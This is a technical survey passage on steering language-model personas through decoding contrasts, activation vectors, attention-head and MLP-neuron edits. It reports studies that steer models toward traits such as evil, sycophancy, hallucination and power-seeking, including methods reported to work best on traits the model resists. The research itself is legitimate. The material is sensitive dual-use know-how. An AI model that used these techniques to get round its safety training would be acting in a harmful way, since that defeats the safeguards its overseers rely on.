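Taking the absolute value of the importance would solve only part of the problem. It would stop the reversal and give weight to the child's age because it affects the draft, but it would also give weight to attributes that reduce the draft's probability for irrelevant reasons. If the model ignored the age completely, the importance would still be zero.

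Liu and colleagues tested worse drafts by sampling replies with more randomness and keeping those with the lowest CharacterRM scores, which lowered the average score from 2.58 to 2.19. The rankings remained fairly stable. On average, 3.66 of the top five attributes matched the original ranking, compared with 3.97 for the better drafts. In a profile with about twenty attributes, little more than one would match by chance. The rating for relevance to the scene fell only from 3.97 to 3.86 out of 5.

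This shows that PDD can tolerate clumsy drafts. But a low-scoring draft may still have the right attributes and express them badly. The experiment did not separate this failure from the one in the answer about 1,538 degrees, which expresses the wrong attributes well. It also measured overlap among the top five attributes, although PDD uses only two, so a swap between second and third place would change the steering but not the measured overlap.

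A draft can therefore show which attributes matter only if the persona already influences it somewhat. This makes PDD more promising for a character with many traits, whose relevant ones change from scene to scene, than for a persona that the model's default assistant behavior suppresses everywhere. OPAD has a similar limitation, but it doesn't have to discover which instruction to strengthen.

Before adding any steering, an operator can test whether the model's drafts are good enough for scoring the attributes. She takes five or ten typical scenes, writes a short reply in character for each and scores the attributes twice, once with the model's draft and once with her own reply. If both scorings usually rank the same two attributes highest, the drafts are good enough. If not, she can use the importance scores from her own replies for similar scenes, or set the weights by hand. For the child,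 setting them by hand would mean always including her age and her lack of science lessons, regardless of the draft.

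## Adding a persona direction to the model's activations

Like prompt-contrast decoding and PDD, activation steering uses a contrast between two prompts, but the operator measures it once, in advance, in the model's activations instead of recomputing it for every token. She stores the result as a steering vector and adds it to the residual stream whenever she wants the persona. This edit affects everything that later layers compute, unlike narrower edits to single attention heads or neurons.

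### From one pair of words to two thousand replies

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a simple version in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream just before a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient c and added it to the activations of a new prompt at the same layer. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". When they added a wedding vector at the most effective layer, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

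The two words in a single pair differ in many ways besides the intended one. Contrastive activation addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues developed for Llama 2, averages over many pairs so that the accidental differences mostly cancel out. The Persona Vectors pipeline (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this for personality traits. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) and *PERSONA* both use this pipeline.

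1. The operator describes the trait. A strong language model then writes five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, 40 questions that should bring it out, and a scoring rubric. For the six-year-old, one pair of instructions might be "Answer as a small child who knows no science" and "Answer as a well-read adult".
2. The pipeline keeps 20 questions for evaluation. It combines each of the other 20 with each instruction, which gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it.
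3. The model that the operator wants to steer writes ten replies to each prompt at temperature 1, or 1,000 replies on each side.
4. A judge model scores the replies from 0 to 100. The software discards replies that should show the trait but score below 50, and replies that should not show it but score above 50. Heyman and Vandeputte also discard replies with a coherence score below 50.
5. At each layer, the software averages the activations over the tokens of each reply, then over all the replies on each side, and subtracts one average from the other.
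6. The operator tries the vectors from several layers and keeps the most effective one.

If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of replies and $\bar h_\ell(y)$ is the average activation of reply $y$ at layer $\ell$, the vector and its use are

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{y\in D^+}\bar h_\ell(y)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{y\in D^-}\bar h_\ell(y), \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + c\,v_\ell$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If the childish replies average (3, 1) and the adult ones (1, 2), subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (2, −1). Both sets of replies are about the melting point of iron and similar questions, so the subtraction removes the topic. Adding c times this vector to a token's activation of (0, 3) gives (2, 2) at c = 1 and (4, 1) at c = 2.

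The filter matters because the model may fall back on its default assistant persona. If half of the "childish" replies actually sound like the adult, the childish average becomes (2, 1.5) and the vector shrinks to (1, −0.5). Doubling c would make up for the loss in this example, but real failed replies also add noise.

The pipeline therefore needs instructions that work at least some of the time. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not build a vector for "evil" this way on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write any positive examples.

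### Choosing the layer and the coefficient

The best layer depends on the model. Across 53 traits, Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Testing every layer takes time, so Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, use a shortcut. They project the activations of texts high and low in a trait onto the trait's direction and calculate the Fisher ratio:

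$$\mathrm{FR}=\frac{(\mu_+-\mu_-)^2}{\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each group. For example, means of 4 and 1 with variances of 1 and 2 give a ratio of 3. The method picks the layer with the highest ratio among the middle layers, which is where the two groups are easiest to tell apart. The trait may not be easiest to change there, so the operator should still test the chosen layer by steering.

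Values of the coefficient c are not directly comparable across papers. Hoppe and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, whereas the Persona Vectors pipeline keeps the original length. In that pipeline, c = 1 moves an activation by the average difference in activations between the two kinds of reply.

The same c also affects different traits very differently. *PERSONA* reports these trait scores:

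| Trait | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

A chat model is already dependable, so steering can add almost no dependability, and self-interest barely rises even at c = 2. Zeng and colleagues similarly found that all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong in both models and hardly changed. In Qwen3-8B, the traits that rose most included hyperbole, impoliteness and hallucination. But the researchers did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the change could come from disturbing the model in general.

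### A prompt as an edit to the activations

A persona prompt also changes the activations, and Heyman and Vandeputte measured how. They took a reply that a model had written under a persona prompt and ran the model on it twice, with and without that prompt. Subtracting the activations at token $i$ gives the prompt's effect there:

$$\Delta_i = h_i^{\text{with prompt}} - h_i^{\text{without prompt}}$$

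An ordinary steering vector would reproduce this effect exactly if $\Delta_i$ had the same direction and length at every token. The researchers consider a shared direction plausible for many traits, but the length varies greatly. A prompt for sycophancy has a strong effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but almost no effect at many other tokens.

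Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction $v$ but calculates a separate strength for each token:

$$h'_i = h_i + c\,\lambda(h_i)\,v, \qquad \lambda(h_i)=\max(0,\; w\cdot h_i + b)$$

For example, if $w\cdot h_i+b$ is 2 at the start of a sentence and −0.5 in the middle of a technical term, the method adds $2cv$ at the first token and nothing at the second. An ordinary vector would add $cv$ at both.

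Training sets $v$, $w$ and $b$ so that the edited activations match those under the persona prompt. It uses only replies in which the prompt worked, according to a judge. The method can edit one layer or all of them. For sycophancy on Llama-3.2-3B, editing all layers brought the activations from layer 10 onwards closer to those under the original prompt than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

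### Results at equal coherence

For a fair comparison, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted c until each method's replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, then looked at the trait scores. The table averages the results for evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Mean-difference vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
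| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The standard mean-difference vector does far worse than the prompt that produced it. All-layer PSR beats the prompt on all three models, but only by about one point on the two Llama models.

Varying the strength from token to token helps a lot when the method edits a single layer. When it edits every layer, varying the strength makes little difference, and constant vectors score higher on the smallest model. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant edit to the relevant tokens. Most of the improvement over the standard vector therefore comes from training the vectors and editing every layer.

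The size of the gap also depends on the coherence requirement. Lowering the required coherence score to 80 raised the mean-difference vector's trait score on Qwen2.5-7B from 34.8 to 74.8.

*PERSONA* reports a much more favourable result for a mean-difference vector. On PersonalityBench with Llama-3-8B, its vectors averaged 9.60, nearly the same as fine-tuning at 9.61. Their lead over prompting was large against a one-adjective prompt, which scored 8.39, but small against prompts with a model-written description of the trait, which scored 9.43. The two studies tested different traits, and the Big Five traits in PersonalityBench mostly conflict less with safety training than evil does. *PERSONA* also did not hold coherence constant when comparing methods.

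Single directions are less suited to precise instructions. Gemma-2-9B followed 71.9% of format rules, such as how many sections to write, with the best activation method and 85.7% with the prompt. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral-7B, the same combination raised it from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

### AxBench and sparse autoencoders

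*AxBench* (2025) tests steering on a much wider range of concepts. Each of the two sets that Heyman and Vandeputte used has 500 of them, and a judge rates every reply from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the question. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}}+1/s_{\text{fluency}}+1/s_{\text{relevance}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, although their ordinary average is 1.5. A method therefore can't make up for gibberish by mentioning the concept more often.

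| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Trained vectors, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| PSR, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

PSR beat the prompt by expressing the concepts more strongly, but on the smaller model its replies became noticeably less relevant to the question. The training examples may contribute to this, because one of *AxBench*'s templates for writing them includes an instruction to make a link to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

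A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a ready-made steering vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the low scores above are partly due to poor selection and labelling of features. With their supervised selection, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. They still fall short of prompting, because LoRA also scored below it on both models, at 0.641 and 0.602.

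### One belief, shifted in two ways

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* explains why prompts and vectors can have such similar effects. In its Bayesian account of in-context examples, each example raises the odds that the model assigns to the persona. A steering vector changes the odds that the model starts with. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up:

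$$\log\frac{p(\text{persona})}{p(\text{default})} = b + a\,c + \gamma N^{\kappa}$$

Here $b$ is the starting value without steering, $a$ is the effect of the vector per unit of c, and $N$ is the number of examples. The exponent κ is below 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. The persona becomes more likely than the default once $N$ passes

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{b+a\,c}{\gamma}\right)^{1/\kappa}$$

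Even a weak vector could replace many examples. For instance, with invented values of $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the model needs 16 examples without steering, nine with a vector that adds 1 to the log odds, and four with a vector that adds 2.

The researchers tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples and five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. The model was asked to answer yes or no to whether it would make a given statement. The equation's predictions for coefficients left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The relationship did not hold at large coefficients, and on Phi-4-mini the vectors had no clear effect.

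Activation steering and prompt contrast also differ in how they affect the answer to a yes-or-no question. If a persona prompt changes the log odds of "yes" by $d$, contrast adds a further $\alpha d$. In this theory, a vector adds $ac$ whatever the question, so it still has an effect when the prompt has none and contrast therefore does nothing. It also adds $ac$ when the prompt alone is already enough, which may be one reason why a constant vector damages long replies. The experiment couldn't test this, because each answer was a single word.

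### Requesting a particular intensity

An operator who wants a mildly sycophantic character has to find the right strength, c, by trial and error, and the right value for one trait is a poor guide to the right value for another. In *PERSONA*'s table, raising c from 0 to 1 increases outgoingness by 40 points but self-interest by only five. Jin and colleagues let the operator request a trait score instead. They measure the average score at several strengths on ten calibration questions, fit the closest curve that never falls as strength increases, and use it to find the strength for the requested score. If a strength of 1 gives a score of 30 and 1.5 gives 50, a request for 40 would use a strength of 1.25.

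Their system, PersonaDose, also replaces the fixed vector with a small trained network $v_\theta$. The network reads a description of the trait and moves each activation in three steps:

$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{T}{3}\,v_\theta\!\left(h_k,\frac{kT}{3},\text{description}\right),\qquad k=0,1,2$$

$T$ sets the strength, as $c$ does for an ordinary vector. The network recalculates the direction at every step, so the activations of two tokens can move in different directions.

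With a coherence floor of 75, PersonaDose averaged 75.1 across evil, sycophancy and hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 41.9 for a mean-difference vector. The averages were 82.3 and 64.0 on Qwen3-8B, and 86.0 and 68.2 on Gemma-3-4B. Most of the gain on these last two models came from evil, where PersonaDose scored 68 points higher on Qwen and 48 points higher on Gemma. The mean-difference vector scored higher for hallucination on both. PersonaDose is therefore most useful for traits that the model resists.

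The researchers then requested scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for each of seven traits, or 28 requests per model. They called a request reachable if the requested score lay on the calibration curve, and tested the reachable requests on ten new questions.

| Model | Reachable requests | Average error | Reachable with coherence of at least 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 of 28 | 6.1 points | 19 |
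| Qwen3-8B | 20 of 28 | 6.2 points | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 of 28 | 4.7 points | 13 |

Gemma has the smallest error, but only half of the requests could be fulfilled on Gemma, and the error excludes the rest. Many low targets are unreachable because PersonaDose can only strengthen a trait. Optimism had just one reachable target on each model, and hallucination had none on Gemma. An ordinary vector with a negative c might reach some of the low targets, since it reduced every trait in the *PERSONA* table.

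A request also applies only to the average score across replies. An average of 40 could mean that every reply is moderately sycophantic, or that 40% of replies score 100 and the rest score 0.

Jin and colleagues compared PersonaDose with four other activation methods but not with a prompt, so their results don't show that an operator needs activation steering to get a mild or strong version of a trait. A prompt such as "flatter the user a little" might work just as well. The calibration would suit any method with an adjustable strength, including prompt contrast, and it worked fairly well for a mean-difference vector on Qwen. In a follow-up with three traits, that vector could reach nine of 12 targets with an average error of 8.2 points, while a further-trained version of PersonaDose reached 11 with an average error of 6.2.

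The operator has to recalibrate whenever the steering method changes. After the extra training on Qwen, the strength needed for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87.

### Adding several traits

If each trait is a direction, an operator should be able to combine traits by adding their vectors. *PERSONA* tested this by turning a standard Big Five questionnaire into scenarios and having a judge score the model's replies. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness.

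The framework can also change the mix between turns. Before each reply, the model reads the character description and the latest message, and predicts a coefficient between −2 and 2 for each of the five dimensions. The software ignores those between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds up the rest. In one example, the model plays a food-truck owner with a long queue who is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model answers politely and methodically, while the steered one begins "Yeah, yeah, I hear you" and complains about being swamped. Across six models, a judge preferred the steered replies to the unsteered ones in 73% to 91% of comparisons.

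Sums become less reliable when the vectors overlap. For two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $q$, the shift along the first is

$$v_1\cdot(c_1v_1+c_2v_2)=c_1+q\,c_2$$

If both coefficients are 2 and $q$ is 0.5, the activation moves 3 units along each direction instead of the intended 2. If $q$ is −0.5, it moves only 1. In *PERSONA*, the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" overlap, probably because the two often occur together in the training texts. An operator can correct for a known overlap by changing the coefficients. With $q=0.5$, a coefficient of 4/3 for each vector gives the intended shift of 2.

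Hoppe and colleagues describe a problem that this correction can't solve. When the operator adds vectors at successive layers, the first vector changes the activations that reach the second layer. The second vector came from unsteered activations, so it may no longer point towards its trait. Their remedy, Sequential Adaptive Steering, creates the vectors one after another. For each trait, they train a simple classifier to separate examples that are high in the trait from those that are low, and use its weights as the vector. The training data for later traits include activations already steered, at random strengths, by the earlier vectors, so the classifier has to find a direction that works whether or not the earlier traits are active.

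The researchers tried to make Llama-3-8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable at the same time. Trait scores run from 1 to 5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so a higher value means less fluent writing.

| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
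| Sequential Adaptive Steering | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

The separately trained vectors hardly changed the personality but nearly tripled the perplexity. The sequential method did much better on both, although the text still became less fluent. The researchers limited generation to 20 tokens, so the result is little evidence of how the method performs on long replies. Replacing one of the early vectors would also require retraining the later ones.

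Zeng and colleagues tested how often traits clash by steering Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. In 64 pairs, both traits remained strong. In 67, one trait dominated, and in 40, both scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. In all 40, both traits were weak in the unsteered model. But the researchers added both vectors at the highest coefficient they had used for single traits, and lower coefficients might have prevented some of these drops.

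*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) gives each persona its own layer and chooses these layers again for every generated token. It scores how closely the recent activations at each layer align with each persona's vector, relative to that layer's usual level. It then subtracts the average score of the other personas from each persona's score and assigns each persona the free layer where the result is highest. While the model is reading the prompt, SYNC instead adds the average of all the vectors at every layer.

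The researchers measured how steeply the judge's score for each trait rose with the coefficient. SYNC had a steeper slope than both a single averaged vector and separate vectors at fixed layers in 21 of 28 tests. For example, with mean-difference vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, its slope for power-seeking was 0.365, compared with 0.026 for the averaged vector and 0.216 for the fixed-layer vectors.

Choosing layers for each token seems to explain only a small part of SYNC's advantage. When the researchers fixed the layers but still steered the prompt, most of the advantage remained, and choosing them for each token significantly improved the slope in only one of four tests. The comparison also gives SYNC stronger steering. Averaging four vectors leaves each trait with a quarter of its strength at the same coefficient, whereas SYNC adds each vector in full during the reply and steers every layer during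 the prompt. The ranking sets no minimum for coherence, so a steeper slope could come with worse text.

An operator who always wants the same two or three traits together can write contrasting instructions for the whole combination and extract a single vector from the replies, so she may not need to combine separate vectors. She can't adjust each trait separately this way, but the vector comes from text in which the model expressed the traits together.

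## Adjusting selected attention heads and neurons

A steering vector shifts the whole residual stream at a layer, including its information about facts, grammar and the user's question. Izawa and colleagues suspect that this is why strong steering damages the text. Several methods therefore edit only a few of the components that write to the stream, either attention heads or neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs).

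### Choosing attention heads with a questionnaire

Personality Activation Search (PAS) is meant to make a model answer like one particular person. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yang and Zhang, 2024) uses data from 307,313 volunteers who had filled in a 120-question personality questionnaire and its 300-question version. Each question is a statement, such as "Trust others", which the volunteer rates on a five-point scale from very inaccurate to very accurate. The paper uses the short questionnaire to set up the method and the long one to test it on 300 representative people.

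1. The software turns the statements into short texts that ask the model whether it agrees and end in "Yes" or "No".
2. The model reads the texts, and the software records the output $x_h$ of every attention head.
3. For each head, the software trains a probe on 60% of the texts. A probe is a simple classifier, here $p=\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta_h\cdot x_h)$, that separates the positive texts from the negative ones.
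4. It checks the probes on the other 40% and keeps the $K$ heads whose probes are most accurate.
5. While the model writes, the software shifts the output of each chosen head along its probe's direction, scaled to length 1:

$$x'_h = x_h + c\,\sigma_h\,\hat\theta_h$$

Here $\sigma_h$ reflects how much the head's output normally varies in that direction. The software tries values of c between 0 and 10 and keeps the one that best reproduces the person's answers.

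Editing 24 of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads worked best. The error was 4.53 with six heads, 4.41 with 24 and 4.82 with 48, where the error is the average distance between the model's and the person's ratings, added up over the five traits.

| Method | Error, Llama-3-8B | Error, Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| PAS | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| The person's 120 answers in the prompt | 5.96 | 5.21 |
| A written description of the person in the prompt | 7.03 | 7.12 |

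An error of 4.41 means the model missed by about 0.9 points per question. Full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model gave an error of 4.89. GPT-4o scored 4.42 with only the 120 answers in its prompt, so PAS raised a small model to the level of a prompted larger one. The long questionnaire contains the short one, so part of the test may repeat questions that the method already used.

Zhu and colleagues report that PAS needs about a sixth of the preparation time of PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and hardly slows the model afterwards. When another group later reran PAS, it took 2.02 seconds per reply, compared with 0.08 for prompting. Shifting 24 short vectors takes almost no computation, so the delay probably comes from the software used in the rerun.

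### Three heads that carry style

A probe can accurately detect a trait from a head's output even if that head has little influence on the reply. Izawa and colleagues instead measured how much each head contributes to the persona vector. They studied six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically helpless character.

They first extracted a mean-difference vector before and after every attention and MLP block. In early layers the persona's direction changed gradually. It then turned sharply at one attention layer, layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, and stayed nearly constant from there on. Within that layer they scored each head $i$:

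$$s_i = v_i\cdot V, \qquad V=\sum_i v_i$$

The vector $v_i$ is the change that the persona prompt causes in head $i$'s contribution to the residual stream, and $V$ is the change for the whole attention layer. The scores add up to the squared length of $V$, so each score can be read as a share of that total. For example, if the vectors for three heads are (3, 1), (1.5, −1) and (−0.5, 0), then $V$ is (4, 0), the scores are 12, 6 and −2, and the first head accounts for 75% of the total.

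In both models, the same three heads scored highest for all six personas, and Izawa and colleagues call them Style Modulation Heads. To test whether the heads matter, they gave Qwen a persona prompt and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in layers 15 and 19. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held steady. Removing random heads had no such effect. Persona prompts therefore seem to work largely through these heads.

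The researchers then compared places to steer by varying the coefficient and calculating the average trait score that each place allowed while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For the humorous persona on Qwen, steering the three heads gave a score of 60.7. Steering the residual stream gave 29.6 just after the attention block and 17.8 after the MLP, the usual place to steer.

Izawa and colleagues also ran the reverse test, keeping the persona prompt and subtracting the vector. Across both kinds of test, adjusting the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and nine of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama were attempts to make it more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Adjusting the residual stream gave a hallucination score of 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads. They conclude that harmful behaviour involves more than style and depends on a wider set of components.

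### Neurons that respond to opposite descriptions

Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction (NPTI) edits MLP neurons in every layer. Deng, Tang and colleagues find these neurons by comparing opposite personalities (*Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, 2024).

1. The model answers about 36,000 questions per trait from PersonalityBench, once with a description of the trait and once with a description of its opposite, such as introversion.
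2. For every neuron, the software counts the share of generated tokens at which its value is above zero. Subtracting the share under the opposite description gives δ.
3. Neurons with δ above 10 percentage points form the positive group, and those below −10 points form the negative group.
4. While the model writes, the software raises the positive neurons and silences the negative ones. To produce the opposite trait, it swaps the groups.

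If $n$ is a neuron's value, the edit is

$$n' = \begin{cases} n + g\,a_{95}\,f(\delta) & \text{positive group}\\ \min(0,n) & \text{negative group}\end{cases} \qquad f(\delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(|\delta|-0.15)}}$$

The number $g$ sets the strength of the edit, and $a_{95}$, the value that the neuron normally exceeds only 5% of the time, keeps the increase in proportion to the neuron's usual range. The function $f$ gives more weight to neurons that separate the two personalities clearly. For example, if a neuron is active at 60% of tokens for an extravert and 30% for an introvert, its δ is 0.3 and $f$ is 0.82. With $a_{95}=2$ and $g=1.4$, the edit adds 2.3. If δ were only 0.12, it would add 1.2.

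The increase does not push the residual stream in a fixed direction, as a steering vector does. In these models the output of an MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i n_i\,u_i\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is the neuron's fixed direction and $u_i$ is a second number that the model computes from the current token. Raising $n_i$ by 2 adds $2u_iw_i$ to the stream. If $u_i$ is close to zero, the edit does nothing, and if $u_i$ is negative, it pushes the other way. The effect can therefore adapt to the context, but it is also harder to predict.

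A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for each trait and for its opposite, and the researchers added the two averages. The maximum is 10. A model that ignored its persona should score about 6, because replies that earn 4 for extraversion earn 2 for introversion. Averaged over the five traits, the results were:

| Model | One-adjective prompt | Detailed prompt | NPTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.39 | 9.43 | 9.43 |
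| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.55 | 8.27 | 9.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.98 | 7.41 | 8.22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.91 | 8.86 | 9.15 |

On Llama, NPTI and the detailed prompt tied. NPTI was better for neuroticism (9.92 against 9.54) and worse for openness (8.50 against 9.21), and its scores varied less from reply to reply. Its fluency was 9.86 out of 10, compared with 9.92 for the detailed prompt. Five human judges also ranked the two almost equally, with average ranks of 2.27 and 2.32 among five methods. On Qwen and Mistral, the detailed prompt did worse than a single adjective, so part of NPTI's lead on those models may be due to a poor description in the prompt.

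Deng and colleagues ran PAS in the same test, where it scored 6.93 and its replies were as fluent as those from prompting. Its edits apparently changed the open-ended replies very little, possibly because PAS learns from texts ending in "Yes" or "No". A probe could partly succeed by detecting those words, which would help more with a questionnaire than with a conversation.

### Retrieving neurons by situation

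NPTI uses the same neurons for a trait, such as extraversion, whatever the topic. *Beyond Static Personas* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted the PersonalityBench questions into 30 topics, such as money and finance, and found the neurons for each topic separately. On a simplified map of the activations, two topics within one trait could lie as far apart as two different traits.

Their method, IRIS (Identify-Retrieve-Steer), stores a vector $v_t$ of neuron activity for each topic $t$. For a new question, the software compares the model's activations under the positive and negative trait prompts, which gives a difference vector Δ. It then weights the topics by their similarity to Δ:

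$$e_t=\frac{\exp(\cos(\Delta,v_t))}{\sum_{s}\exp(\cos(\Delta,v_s))}, \qquad n'=n+\sum_{t} e_t\,g\,a_{95}\,f(\delta_t)$$

The second sum covers the topics in which the neuron belongs to the positive group. IRIS silences a negative neuron only if it belongs to a topic with a weight above 0.10.

The first formula reduces the differences between topics, although Wei and colleagues write that it accentuates them. If the best-matching topic has a cosine similarity of 0.6 and the other 29 have 0.2, the best gets a weight of 4.9% and each of the others 3.3%, so the formula averages over all the topics almost equally. A neuron that matters in every topic gets nearly the full increase, while one that matters in a single topic gets a few per cent of it. If the code follows the formula, IRIS mainly favours neurons that are useful in every topic.

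The silencing step has a similar problem. A topic's weight can exceed 0.10 only if its cosine similarity is about 1.2 higher than that of the others, on a scale from −1 to 1. At that cut-off, IRIS would silence almost nothing. This would explain why raising the cut-off from 0.10 to 0.20 hardly changed fluency.

The paper checks IRIS's retrieval against a separate topic classifier. The classifier's topic was among IRIS's top two for 6% to 27% of the questions, depending on the trait and the question set, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The paper calls this high accuracy. Most of the figures are roughly double the chance level or better, but IRIS still misses the topic for most questions, and it does no better than chance for agreeableness on PersonalityBench.

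IRIS nevertheless scored 9.59 on PersonalityBench with Llama-3-8B, compared with 9.43 for NPTI, at nearly the same fluency. The whole gain came from openness, which rose from 8.50 to 9.63, while agreeableness and conscientiousness fell slightly. On a new set of 450 questions spread evenly over the topics, IRIS scored 9.26, the detailed prompt 9.10 and NPTI 9.09. Human judges ranked IRIS first for 35% of the questions, the detailed prompt for 29% and NPTI for 19%. These results support the claim that IRIS improves on NPTI, but they don't show that the improvement comes from matching the situation. Showing that would require a comparison with equal weights for all topics.

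### Finer facets of a trait

Psychologists divide each Big Five trait into six facets. Extraversion includes assertiveness and cheerfulness, for example, and a character can easily have one without the other. The features of a sparse autoencoder may be specific enough to separate such facets. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) ranks the features of one layer by how strongly they support or suppress a trait. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) argues that features like these are well suited to personality. Izawa and colleagues are more doubtful, because many features respond to single words or short passages, and training from a different random start can produce different features.

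Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Persona Control*, built vectors for all 30 facets. For each facet, a language model wrote 250 short sentences that express it and 250 minimally changed ones that express the opposite. The autoencoder converts these into feature values with averages $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. The method starts from the difference on a selected set of features:

$$v=(\mu^+-\mu^-)\odot m$$

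The mask $m$ is 1 for the selected features and 0 for the rest. Training then adjusts $v$ so that adding it to a negative example moves the example towards the positive average and away from the negative one. The autoencoder translates $v$ back into an ordinary activation vector, which the software adds to the residual stream in one middle layer. The edit therefore affects the whole layer, even though only a few features are selected. Before each reply, the language model picks the facets that the question calls for.

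The researchers tested 26 characters with 44 questions set in concrete situations. A character counts as correct only if a judge model correctly identifies all five traits from the answers. Replies that are repetitive or fall out of character count as faulty.

| Method | Correct, Qwen3-4B | Correct, Mistral-7B | Faulty replies, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait labels in the prompt | 30.7% | 42.3% | 1.3% |
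| Mean-difference vectors | 76.9% | 84.7% | 25.6% |
| Autoencoder vectors | 76.9% | 80.8% | 3.1% |
| Mean-difference vectors and labels | 81.0% | 46.2% | 1.4% |
| Autoencoder vectors and labels | 88.5% | 88.5% | 3.8% |

One character changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, so the two kinds of vector are about equally accurate on their own. The autoencoder vectors caused far fewer faulty replies on Mistral, but they were added to only one layer, while the mean-difference vectors were added to every layer. That alone, rather than the autoencoder's features, could explain the difference. The test scores only the five broad traits, so it doesn't measure whether the assertiveness vector also changes cheerfulness.

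### How precise the edits are

The evidence for precision is strongest for the Style Modulation Heads, since removing them weakens the persona and affects little else. However, the same three heads are used for different traits, such as humour and evil, and which trait appears depends only on the direction of the shift.

NPTI is less selective than its name suggests, identifying around 20,000 neurons per trait in Llama-3-8B, or about 4% of the model's MLP neurons. Raising neuroticism also lowered accuracy on common-sense questions from 76.5% to 69.5%. Deng and colleagues found that the replies had become anxious and unsure, so the drop may be a consequence of the trait itself. They scored only the trait they were changing. To test whether the neurons are specific to one trait, an experiment could raise extraversion and score the other four traits as well.

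The procedures carry over to new models better than the specific heads or neurons, which an operator has to find again for each model. The search may be harder on larger models. Izawa and colleagues found style heads in several layers of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B. Even on one model, the right strength $g$ depends on the questions. Wei and colleagues used $g=1.4$ for Llama-3-8B on PersonalityBench and $g=1.1$ on their own question set.

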